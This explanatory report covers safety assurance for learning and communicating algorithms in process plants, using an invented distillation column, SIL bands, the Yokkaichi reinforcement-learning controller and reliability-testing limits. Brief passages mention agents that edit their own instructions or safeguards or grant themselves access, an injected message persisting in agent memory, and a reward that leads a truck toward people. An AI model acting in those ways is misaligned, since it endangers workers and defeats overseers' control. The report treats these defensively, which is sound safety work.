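# Safety assurance for algorithms that change themselves and communicate with each other in high-risk industries

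## What these algorithms are and what safety assurance means

Safety assurance means using evidence and argument to justify the belief that a system is safe enough to use. In high-risk industries, where a failure can kill many people at once, engineers have for decades applied it to one kind of automation, software that follows rules people wrote in advance and changes only when people change it. Such software shuts down reactors, closes refinery valves and helps fly aircraft. Aviation shows how good the results can be, though they depend on much besides software. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, gives the 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

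Two newer kinds of algorithm make this practice harder. Some change their own rules by learning from data, and some act on messages from other algorithms with no person in between. In *Safety in the Digital Age*, Le Coze and Antonsen list hospitals, railways, aviation, nuclear plants, refineries, dams and pipelines among the systems that such algorithms could affect, and ask which of the resulting problems are new. A fair number are old, so most established safety engineering terms still apply.

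### Rules that people write and rules that come from data

An algorithm is a finite set of rules of the form "if this happens, take these actions in this order". A gas plant's emergency shutdown system follows such rules, closing certain valves and stopping certain pumps when certain conditions hold. A written procedure for opening a valve on a pressurised line is also an algorithm, in which the operator opens the valve to 5 per cent, then 20, then 50, and then fully. A computer carries out the shutdown and a person turns the valve, but in both cases somebody who understood the plant chose every rule, and anybody can read the rules and object to them. Control or protection software with rules like these is called static automation.

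A learned model gets its rules another way. Take an invented distillation column, which will serve as the example from here on. A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, the lighter part rises as vapour, and a condenser at the top cools the vapour back to liquid. More steam gives a purer product, up to a point, and it also raises the pressure. An engineer who writes static automation would work out a rule for the steam valve from knowledge of the column. A learning controller begins instead with a general formula that has adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A very small one might predict the pressure a few minutes ahead like this:

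pressure = a + b × steam flow + c × feed flow + d × cooling-water temperature

The parameters a, b, c and d start with arbitrary values. The training program applies the formula to the plant's past records, compares each prediction with the pressure that the sensors recorded, and combines the errors into one score, the loss. It then shifts the four parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process many times. The controller uses the final four values, which were set by training and not chosen by a person, to determine how far it can open the steam valve.

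The National Academies describe the same procedure for neural networks, which have millions or billions of parameters. They note that training rarely reduces the loss to zero, and that even a model with zero loss on its training data may make errors on new data.

Reinforcement learning, another common method, does not need recorded right answers. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for them, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, gives the example of an autonomous truck that earns a reward each time it detects a nearby person. The reward is intended to help the truck avoid people, but it may lead the truck to seek them out. A column controller rewarded for purity per tonne of steam would have a similar gap, because its reward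 would not account for pressure unless somebody included it.

In conventional development, as the IET guide describes, engineers start from a safety requirement, break it down into increasingly detailed specifications, and end with code, checking for errors at each stage. They can't check everything, but the software behaves predictably across a known range of inputs, which compensates for much of what they can't check. A learned model lacks this chain from requirement to code. No one can trace the value of b back to a requirement that the column must not burst. The plant's records don't supply the link either, because operators never allow the dangerous state in normal running. The National Academies warn against trusting a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, which for the column means the high pressures where a mistake would do the most harm. This uncertainty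 is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing or mistaken knowledge rather than chance, and it is one reason why tests before deployment can't prove that the model is safe.

Engineers can install a controller as a fixed model, meaning that its parameters stop changing before it goes into use. Evidence about a fixed model stays relevant as long as the plant and the inputs remain much the same. If they change gradually, which engineers call drift, the evidence becomes less relevant.

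The alternative is learning in operation, where the program keeps adjusting the parameters while the controller runs the plant. If dirt slowly builds up in the condenser and changes how the pressure responds to steam, the parameters adjust without anyone retuning the controller. But the controller running in June is then no longer the one that engineers tested in January, and nobody has approved the changes. According to the IET guide, where learning can affect safety, learning in operation is not consistent with conventional functional safety standards. Those standards call for an impact assessment and revalidation, a repeat of the tests and analysis that showed the system to be acceptable, before a changed system goes back into service, so a controller that updates itself every minute would need both every minute.

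Both arrangements count as self-modifying algorithms because a learning process sets the rules in each. People who discuss "AI in control rooms" often don't say which one they mean. The owners of the hypothetical column have trained its controller on past records but have not decided whether it may keep learning in operation.

### Algorithms that act on each other's messages

The column shares its steam supply with several other units, and the boilers can't always produce enough for all of them, so a second algorithm divides the steam. It receives a request from the column controller and replies with the amount available, and each algorithm acts on the other's message without waiting for a person. The two are communicating algorithms, a term that also covers algorithms that pass each other measurements or set points (the target values a controller tries to hold).

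Ordinary controllers have long exchanged signals. When a controller learns, the content of its messages can depend on parameters that have changed since anyone last checked them, even though the message format stays the same. The IET guide recommends that analysts trace these connections even where the learned component has no safety role of its own. In the guide's example, a fault in a sensor network that uses learned pattern recognition can send false input to a safety device that relies on the network. The guide also notes that a formal analysis can miss an accident sequence because the behaviour of the whole system may depend on how its parts interact.

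### Hazards, safety functions and demands

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the hot flammable liquid and vapour under pressure in the column. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare explosion and a frequent minor burn can both matter. The National Academies consider a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting, and they reject the common idea that a system is simply safe or unsafe. For example, people tolerate more risk in a military aircraft than in the same aircraft carrying airline passengers. Engineers have to settle the tolerable level with companies, regulators and the public, because they can't calculate it from the physics of the plant.

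Plants usually divide the work between control and protection. Control keeps the process within its normal limits from minute to minute. Protection acts only when the process starts to leave its safe limits, and brings it to a safe state. *Control systems*, guidance from the British regulator HSE (Health and Safety Executive), uses "trip" for a protective system that acts when a measurement passes a set value. It also requires protection to be sufficiently independent of control. A shared power supply or sensor can defeat that independence.

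The column has a high-pressure trip with its own sensor, logic and steam shutoff valve. The trip is static automation. It receives no messages from the two algorithms, and neither can alter it.

Cutting off the steam at high pressure is a safety function, an action that keeps a hazard from causing harm. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety functions carried out by electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. In an example from its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), a valve should stop a vessel from rupturing by opening within two seconds once the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. The hazard analysis determines that action, and a separate risk assessment determines how reliably the equipment has to perform it.

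One measure of reliability is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety function doesn't work when it has to act. HSE uses this measure for functions that have to act no more than about once a year. For functions that act more often, or all the time, it counts dangerous failures per hour instead.

IEC 61508 divides required reliability into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The IEC expresses these levels as risk reduction factors. For a function that acts only on demand, its probability of failure is one divided by that factor.

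| Safety integrity level | Risk reduction factor | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | more than 10, up to 100 | 0.1 to 0.01 |
| SIL 2 | more than 100, up to 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.001 |
| SIL 3 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 | 0.001 to 0.0001 |
| SIL 4 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 |

In an IEC illustration, a safety function reduces risk by a factor of 80, so an accident that would kill one person about every 10 years happens about every 800 years instead. This is a SIL 1 function, although a caption on the same slide contradicts the adjacent table and calls it SIL 2. The function makes the accident rarer but no less severe. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor through logic to valve, so calling a piece of software "SIL 2" is shorthand at best.

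The SIL bands concern two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures come from wear and decay, and engineers can estimate their rate. Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as a wrong specification, a software error or a careless modification. An error in a learned model is a systematic failure, because it doesn't come from wear. IEC says SILs exist because systematic failures are important, and cites a study of the causes of 34 control-system incidents. The primary cause was specification in 44 per cent of them, changes after commissioning in 20 per cent, design and implementation in 15 per cent, operation and maintenance in 15 per cent, and installation and commissioning in 6 per cent. The sample is small and comes from conventional systems, but one incident in five began with a change to a working system, even though people made those changes and could have reviewed them first.

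The demand rate deserves as much attention as the SIL. A control system with no safety function can still affect safety, because the trip has to act each time the system lets the process run out of bounds. HSE therefore expects designers to consider the failure rates and failure modes of ordinary controls wherever these could raise the number of demands. The IET guide makes the same point about learned systems, which may increase the demands on a safety-related system, so the learning controller can make the column more dangerous without altering the trip.

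### Layers of protection and the safety case

Most plants rely on several barriers, called layers of protection. A typical plant has a control system, an alarm that an operator answers, a trip, a relief valve, and perhaps a wall around the tank to hold a spill. People are part of any layer that depends on them, and they are not very reliable. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action once in 10 demands, and it accepts no failure rate lower than once in 100, even with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

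Layer of protection analysis quantifies this arrangement. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure, and compares the result with the tolerable frequency. If the result is too high, the gap determines how reliable the safety function must be. The method became more widely accepted in Britain after the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot. A task group of industry and regulators suggested it as a more consistent way to determine SILs, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. The simple multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and two layers that read the same pressure sensor can both fail when the sensor does.

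A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It is written so that others can judge it. The stated use and place matter a good deal for learned systems. The National Academies observe that the approach succeeds only where the system works in conditions similar to those its designers considered, so somebody must first describe those conditions.

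The duty-holder is the organisation legally responsible for the safety of a site or activity, here the company that runs the column. The regulator is the public authority that enforces the law and can challenge the duty-holder's case. In Britain the legal test is whether the duty-holder has reduced the risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company that has met its numerical target must therefore still consider whether it could reasonably do more.

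The duty-holder can usually make its case for established technology by following recognised standards. Where none fit, the IET guide says the duty-holder can argue from first principles, and should take a precautionary approach if the consequences could be severe and there is real uncertainty. In 2024 the guide found no generally agreed body of knowledge on what would be enough to assure the safety of AI in these functions.

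### The column's figures

The column example uses three invented figures. The trip faces 0.1 demands a year, or one every ten years on average. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. The tolerable frequency of overpressure, meaning pressure beyond what the vessel can safely hold, is 0.001 a year, or once in a thousand years. The company chose the tolerable frequency, and the trip's reliability depends on its equipment and maintenance. The demand rate depends on how the two algorithms run the column, so it can change when the algorithms change.

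## Classifying the system and deciding whether to use it

The column's owners first need to know what can change in the two algorithms, which they can find out before anyone runs a test. A useful record lists, for each algorithm, what can change, who or what changes it, what the algorithm may act on, and which other algorithms it receives information from. If an entry is blank, someone has to call the supplier.

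### What can change, and who changes it

The table lists the kinds of change roughly in order from easiest to hardest to assure. European machinery law uses the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" for systems that learn.

| Kind of change | Who or what makes it | What the duty-holder has to show before use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Nobody, once the model is in use | The installed version is the tested version, it is good enough for the stated use, and somebody will notice drift |
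| Model retrained offline and released as a new version | Engineers, at each release | The same again for every version, and a way back to the old one |
| Parameters that adapt in operation within set limits | The learning process, inside limits that people set | Every combination of values inside the limits is safe, and the learning process can't move the limits |
| Learning in operation without such limits | The learning process | The plant stays safe whatever the algorithm does |
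| Software agent that edits its own instructions, memory or code | The agent | The plant stays safe whatever the agent does, and the agent can't edit its safeguards or give itself new access |

Each release of a retrained model needs far more retesting than an ordinary software patch, and possibly a new hazard analysis. When a programmer fixes a bug in written code, engineers can usually show which parts of the program the fix affects, and retest those. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that this doesn't work for a learned model because changes to the training data or process alter its behaviour in ways that nobody can feasibly predict. Behaviour sometimes changes even on inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining, so the new version may fix one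 error and introduce several others.

Limits on parameters are less useful the more parameters a system has, because there are more combinations to check. For example, suppose the owners let each of the four parameters in the column's pressure formula move by 10 per cent either way. An engineer could check the 16 combinations of extreme values in an afternoon, but those cover the values in between only if the column behaves smoothly across the range. With 20 parameters there are 1,048,576 combinations of extremes, and a neural network has more than anyone could check. Limiting the output is usually easier, for instance by capping how far the steam valve can open.

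Adelard concludes that assuring an algorithm that learns without limits would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases. It would allow such learning only in applications where the duty-holder can tolerate any future behaviour of the algorithm. This means that the rest of the system carries on as normal whatever the algorithm outputs, and nothing has to judge whether the output is right. Something simple has to bound the outputs, such as a cap in ordinary software or a valve that physically can't pass more than a certain flow. An algorithm that tunes settings within a range could qualify if every combination of settings in that range is safe.

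Adelard says the duty-holder must also show that the learned component is better than a conventional one, because a random number generator kept within the same bounds would pass that test too. This is a consultancy's judgement about nuclear sites and has no legal force. But the reasoning doesn't depend on radioactivity, and the IET guide reached much the same conclusion from the functional safety standards, so the requirement probably applies to refineries too.

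The case in the last row of the table is easy to miss. A software agent is a program that uses a language model to plan steps and operate tools. The model is often fixed, so a supplier can truthfully answer "no" when a customer asks whether it learns in operation, but the agent's behaviour can still change. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens through the harness, the software around the model that holds its instructions, memory, workflows and tools. After the agent does some work, a scoring program or a person assesses the result, the system revises the harness, and later runs load the revised version. Learning a reusable procedure counts as this kind of change, but saving a log under fixed rules doesn't. A better question for the supplier is what the next run will load that an earlier run wrote.

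Wei and colleagues also derive a rule for accepting revisions. The system compares each candidate with the current version on m fresh tasks, scoring the loss on each task from 0 to 1, and accepts the candidate only if its average loss is lower by more than this margin:

margin = √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

K is the number of candidates in each round, T is the number of rounds, and δ is the accepted chance that the rule ever lets through a revision that is worse on average. With K = 5, T = 10 and δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.05 requires about 5,500 fresh test tasks in every round. The system can't reuse tasks from earlier rounds, because candidates shaped by those tasks would look better than they are.

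Few plants could supply 5,500 independent upsets. Even if one could, the rule covers only average performance on the kinds of task seen so far, and a revision can improve the average but perform worse in a rare emergency. For physical equipment, the same paper recommends keeping emergency stops, force and speed limits, and authorisation checks where the agent can't edit them. These protections matter because restoring an earlier version of the software can't undo an injury. Most of the paper's worked examples come from office and software tasks, so it is better evidence about how these agents change than about how they would behave in a plant.

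### Which messages the algorithm acts on

Communication also comes in grades, and each one adds to what the duty-holder has to show:

- No messages. The duty-holder has to confirm that there really are none, and then look for what the algorithms share anyway. Two controllers on one steam main affect each other through the steam pressure without exchanging any data.
- One-way data in a fixed format, such as a purity estimate from a learned sensor model. The receiving algorithm has to cope with values that are missing, late, or wrong but believable. A new version of the sender should trigger a check of the receiver.
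- Two-way exchange of set points. Each algorithm's output feeds the other's input, so tests on each one alone don't cover the pair. The duty-holder has to show that the two settle down together, using the exact versions installed. Three versions of each make nine possible pairs.
- Free-form messages between agents, for instance in ordinary English. Nobody can list the possible messages, so the duty-holder has to show that no message, whatever it contains, can lead to an unsafe action. In practice that means checking the action itself before it reaches the plant.

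The two gradings affect each other. Adelard warns that a learned controller can be unusually sensitive to noise and may oscillate when its input is almost constant. If it sends set points to a partner, the partner receives the oscillation too. If an agent has a lasting memory, an instruction slipped into one message can persist into later tasks. A model that receives free-form messages and remembers them therefore belongs near the bottom of the first table, even if its parameters are fixed.

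### What the algorithm may act on

Adelard proposes four levels of autonomy. At the information level, the system gives operators facts or displays to interpret. At the advice level, it suggests actions, and an operator has to accept each one. At the limited control level, it acts by itself within a narrow scope, such as one actuator or one parameter up to a preset limit, and an operator can step in. At the full autonomy level, it plans complex sequences of actions across several interdependent systems, probably with little oversight.

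The levels without direct control aren't automatically safe. An operator can often check a displayed temperature against another instrument, but checking the reasons behind advice is much harder, and people come to rely on advice that has usually been right. Limited control is easier to analyze in one respect, because a single valve can be set wrong in only a few ways, mainly too far open or too far closed. Predicting when the algorithm will set it wrong is still difficult.

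Nobody can even list all the actions a fully autonomous system might take. A monitor can't check whether the system's plan is sound, so it can only react once the plant is entering an unsafe state. Adelard expects such systems to be used only where they have no safety significance or are physically confined, as with a robot in an enclosed space. It advises the nuclear sector to develop assurance methods for limited control and lower levels of autonomy before attempting full autonomy.

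### What the international standards offer

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), classifies a system by its relation to the safety function. The AI may be part of a safety function, control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, or help engineers design safety functions. Usage levels divide these categories further. The document is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements.

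| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but can't make its decisions, for example a diagnostic aid |
| B1 | Helps only in development, where it can make decisions about the function automatically |
| B2 | Helps only in development and can't make such decisions |
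| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Sits outside the safety function, and segregation and control of its behaviour stop it from having any effect |

A separate scale, the technology class, describes how far existing methods can assure safety. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can still identify the properties the system needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III, nobody can yet do this. By Adelard's reasoning, a model that learns without limits would be Class III wherever its behaviour affects safety.

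The IET guide describes a three-step fallback that follows much the same logic. First, engineers apply the existing standards to every part of the system that allows it. Where the standards can't be applied, they find equivalent safety principles and justify the equivalence. If they can't do that either, they keep the AI away from anything that affects safety. The first step covers more than it seems to, because much of an AI system is conventional sensors, wiring and code.

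ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, with the same scope. They registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which is to contain the requirements, as a new project in May 2024. Part 2 is to give guidance, and Part 3 has the worked examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Once complete, the specification should matter more than the report, because it will have requirements that a duty-holder can claim to have met.

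### What industry uses today

There is no good census of these systems. The nearest thing in Britain is *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a study by HSE staff of 247 examples of AI use from 14 sectors. Of these, 150 came from an anonymous online survey between August and November 2024, and HSE staff supplied the rest. The researchers then used software to group the descriptions.

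Health and safety management, which includes drafting risk assessments, was the largest named group at 25.9 per cent. Control of plant or equipment was next at 21.0 per cent, or about 52 examples, though this group also includes warehouse forklifts, quarry vehicles and drones. Some process plants reported models that set fill-level limits and monitor for overpressure, which is uncomfortably close to a safety function. A third of the examples were classed as "Other".

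These percentages describe only the people who chose to respond, so they can't be read as national figures. The sorting software agreed with human judgement on 84 per cent of a sample of 100. The "don't know" answers may be more informative. Between 6 and 11 per cent of answers in the broad groups, and 23.5 per cent for computer vision, didn't identify the type of technology. Chambers and colleagues suggest that many buyers don't understand what is inside the products they buy. Their published classification scheme records sector, type of output and maturity, among other things, but has no field for whether a model keeps learning in use, so nobody can tell where the 52 control examples would fall in the table of changes.

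A butadiene purification column at Yokkaichi in Japan is much better documented. The automation company Yokogawa and the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, put a reinforcement learning controller on it. The controller had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible, even though the weather could quickly upset the balance. Conventional control hadn't managed this, so operators had been adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

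According to Yokogawa (2022), the project began in August 2020. The algorithm learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked the model against past operating records and live data, and asked experienced operators if they were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 account of a talk by an ENEOS manager, adds that for six months the operators read the model's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The model then controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In Adelard's terms, the same model moved from advice to something like limited control, so the autonomy level describes how a plant uses a model rather than the model itself.

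The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. In March 2023, after almost a year of operation, Yokogawa (2023) announced the plant's formal adoption of the controller. The controller had been in use for more than four years by the time of the Control Global account.

The ENEOS manager said the model "was never the only safety barrier". The plant kept its existing alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, throughout. Written rules limited what the model could do, operators could switch it off and return to conventional operation, and the companies had planned how to respond to a malfunction.

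The AI control model at Yokkaichi probably did not learn while it was running. It trained on the simulator, not on the plant, and Yokogawa presents it as a strength that "the same AI control model" stayed in use after the plant was modified. Both facts suggest that the model was fixed, though none of these accounts says outright that learning was off. Yokkaichi is therefore probably not evidence that plants can safely run self-modifying algorithms.

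The evidence also comes entirely from the companies involved, and Control Global published its account as part of coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. The reported 40 per cent cut in steam use is relative to manual control, so it doesn't show how the model would compare with a good conventional controller on a column where one works. None of the accounts reports how often the interlocks or the shutdown system had to act before or after the change, which is the figure a safety assessor would want most. Four years without model-related problems is encouraging, but it is a short time to learn about events that happen once in ten years.

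### Classifying the column, and the conventional alternative

In the invented column's record, the controller has trained parameters, acts on one steam valve and exchanges messages with the steam-sharing algorithm. This makes it a case of limited control with two-way communication. The steam-sharing algorithm, assumed here to be a learned model too, affects several units at once, so it falls somewhere between limited control and full autonomy. Both algorithms are outside the trip but can change its demand rate, which puts them at usage level C.

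The owners have to decide whether to let the controller learn in operation, and the record makes that decision easier. The column fails Adelard's test of tolerance, because a bad adjustment can raise the pressure until the trip has to act. A duty-holder can still argue that other equipment prevents the harm, but that argument depends on the demand rate. In the invented figures, the trip faces 0.1 demands a year and fails 0.005 of the time, so an overpressure occurs about 0.0005 times a year, half the tolerable frequency of 0.001. The company misses its target if the demand rate rises above 0.2 a year. A controller that adjusts itself every minute could exceed that rate long before anyone had counted enough demands to notice. The sensible choice is a fixed model, which engineers retrain offline and release as a new version when needed.

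They should also ask whether the column needs a learned model at all. Adelard points out that if engineers can work out the correct output for any input, conventional software is probably the better solution. The Yokkaichi team chose its column on similar grounds, avoiding places where PID control (the standard feedback loop, which adjusts a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target) or model-based "advanced process control" already worked well.

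Conventional methods could handle much of the control work on the invented column. A feedback loop could hold the temperature that determines purity. The condenser takes months to get dirty, so an engineer could retune the loop every quarter. A written priority list could divide the steam. The learned controller might do better when feed, cooling water and steam supply all change at once. The owners can check this by tuning a conventional controller properly and comparing the two on steam use, purity and how often the pressure comes near the trip setting. If they perform about equally, the learned controller is hard to justify under ALARP, because it adds uncertainty for no gain. If the conventional controller wastes enough steam to matter, the owners have a reason to continue with the learned one, as a fixed model, and need to find out what they can learn about it from tests.

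## Working out what testing before deployment can show

The column's owners have chosen a fixed model and want to test it before it controls the steam valve. Any test will differ from the plant in some ways, and they have to judge which differences matter. John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers come to trust technology, has based a theory of accidents on that judgement and how it can go wrong.

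### What the fuselage tests left out

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the Boeing 737 was at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. The pilots managed to land, but a flight attendant died and 65 of the 90 people on board were injured.

Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a torn skin. Strips called tear straps divided the skin into panels 10 inches square. A crack was supposed to turn when it reached a strap, so the skin would flap open around one panel and release the pressure harmlessly. For extra safety, the design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as predicted. To test for metal fatigue, it pressurised and depressurised a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the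 design life, and found no major cracks.

The aircraft that failed was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air. The glue between its skin sheets had not bonded properly during manufacture. Salt water got into the gaps, and the corrosion forced the sheets apart and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks grew along a row of rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the tear straps couldn't stop. Boeing had tested a new, well-bonded, dry fuselage by repeating pressure cycles, because engineers believed that the number of cycles determined how a fuselage aged.

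Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a false belief that engineers had good reasons to hold. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) gives the general argument. The number of factors that might affect a test result is potentially infinite, and testers can control only some of them. They choose which ones to control using a theory of what matters, and the test can't check that theory because the test was built on it. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance.

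Not everyone would call the Aloha accident unavoidable. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their skins crack. Downer replies that such signs look like warnings only in hindsight. But his point about testing doesn't depend on who was to blame. Boeing learned almost nothing about corroded, badly bonded fuselages from the 150,000 test cycles, and would have learned no more by running another 150,000.

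### Finding an algorithm's assumptions

The column's trip also depends on assumptions, for example that the sensor reads the true pressure and that the valve closes before the pressure can rise much further. These could be wrong, and the designers have probably missed others. But an engineer who joins the company next year can read the assumptions they wrote down, disagree with them and propose a test.

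Even a learned model that no longer changes has assumptions that nobody wrote. In 2016, for example, researchers trained a program to tell criminals from other people by their faces. The pictures of criminals came from the police and the rest were ordinary photographs, so the program mostly learned to detect smiles. Smiling wasn't in any of its rules, and the program would have looked accurate on more test pictures from the same two sources.

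Suppose the column's records cover five years in which the cooling water never rose above 24°C. The trained controller then relies on a level of condenser performance that may not hold in a hot summer. The owners can find this gap by checking the range of each measurement in the records. Missing combinations are harder to find. For example, the records may include days with warm water and days with high feed flow, but no day with both.

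If the controller learns in operation, its assumptions can also change after the test as it learns from new records that the owners haven't examined. With offline retraining, the owners can at least examine the new data before they release each version.

Better AI doesn't remove this problem. Some safety researchers argued separately in the early 2020s that AI could do only narrow tasks and had no common sense or grasp of cause and effect. That argument is now partly out of date. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) credits current foundation models, which are large models trained for many tasks, with powerful abilities in perception, reasoning and planning. It also describes their behaviour as opaque and driven by data. A more capable controller might notice that the cooling water is unusually warm, but it would still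 act on what it had learned about warm water, and the owners would still need to check whether that was correct.

### Boundary values and missing answers

Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values, the inputs at which the program's behaviour should change. If the column's trip acts at 8 bar, they try 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1. They can skip most other values because the code contains a single comparison with 8, so anyone reading it can see that its behaviour does not change at 6.3.

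This method depends on being able to read the code. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers can't assume software behaves smoothly. A beam that holds 50 tonnes will almost certainly hold 40, but a program correct for an input of 50 may be wrong for 40. Software fails on particular combinations of events, which may not look extreme.

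Nobody knows where the boundaries are in a learned model. Adelard notes that the model's output often varies irregularly with its input, so testers who get correct results at two neighbouring points can infer little about the points between them. Without that inference, they would have to try every input. A controller with 20 sensor readings, each limited to 10 values, has 10²⁰ possible inputs, which would take about three million years to test at a million tests a second.

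Testers want to measure how much of the input space their tests have covered. Coverage is hard even to define for images because, as the National Academies point out, every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, says adequate measures are still missing. One candidate, neural coverage, counts how many of a network's internal units the tests activate, but Zheng and colleagues consider it limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

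A test also needs a correct answer to compare with the output. The trip should leave the valve either open or shut, but the correct opening for the learned controller might be 41 or 44 per cent, and nobody can say which. Adelard explains that the correct behaviour in complex optimisation tasks may not be known precisely, so engineers can't write a complete specification or list every possible failure.

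The owners can still test for outcomes they know to be unacceptable. They can check that the pressure stays below the trip setting, the product meets its specification, and the valve doesn't swing back and forth. These tests are worth running, but they can miss an error that hasn't yet had time to do damage. For example, a valve opening that is slightly too wide may cause no trouble until the condenser gets dirty.

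Errors in a learned model are systematic, but nobody can describe in advance which inputs cause them. Adelard therefore finds it more practical to treat them as random. The owners can then run the controller under realistic conditions, count its failures and use statistics to estimate the failure rate.

### How long a system has to run without failing

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, use this model for software that receives a steady stream of inputs. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is:

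P(no failures in T hours) = e^(−λT)

If the test ends without a failure, the true rate is probably low, but the testers may also have been lucky. At 95 per cent confidence, they rule out any rate that would have given them less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is about 3.0, so:

hours needed ≈ 3.0 / failure rate

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one copy running non-stop |
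|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ an hour | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ an hour | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ an hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ an hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row is a real target for civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions an hour, though this excluded software faults. They don't consider the number excessive, because across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. For comparison, the National Academies note that a 5 per cent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Errors per image and failures per hour are different units, but the gap is very large.

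If engineers replace a controller every month, each version runs for about 730 hours. By the same formula, a month without failures supports only the claim that the controller fails at most about 0.004 times an hour, or 36 times a year. It may be far more reliable than that, but a month is too short to show it.

For the column, the important failure is the controller letting the pressure rise until the trip has to act. In the invented figures, the company meets its target only if this happens no more than 0.2 times a year. Showing that the controller meets this limit would take 15 years of operation without a single demand on the trip. Even if the true rate were 0.1 a year, half the limit, the controller would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through those 15 years without one. The trip is much easier to test because technicians can create demands on a test rig. To show that it fails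 on no more than 0.005 of demands, they need about 600 correct responses in a row, which takes 30 days at 20 tests a day.

Testing more copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a first failure. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing, and even with 10,000 copies the first failure would take 114 years. They add that cost rarely allows more than 10 copies. Copies that learn in operation help even less because each learns from its own experience, so they gradually become different systems.

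Butler and Finelli's calculation also assumes that the chance of failure per input stays constant. If it changes over time, they say, testers have to estimate it separately for each period of interest, which takes even more testing. They were writing about conventional software, but algorithms that learn in operation create the same difficulty.

Another possible shortcut is to fix each fault that appears and predict the reliability of the repaired program from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour after about 17 repairs, assuming one input a minute. But finding the last fault alone would take 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal operation. The estimates for the six programs ranged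 from 19 to 66 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so engineers spend increasingly long looking for faults that matter less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

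They also doubt the usual assumption that each repair works. A repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad it might be. They think confidence in the repaired program can come only from running it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The problem is worse for a retrained model, because the change isn't confined to a few lines of code.

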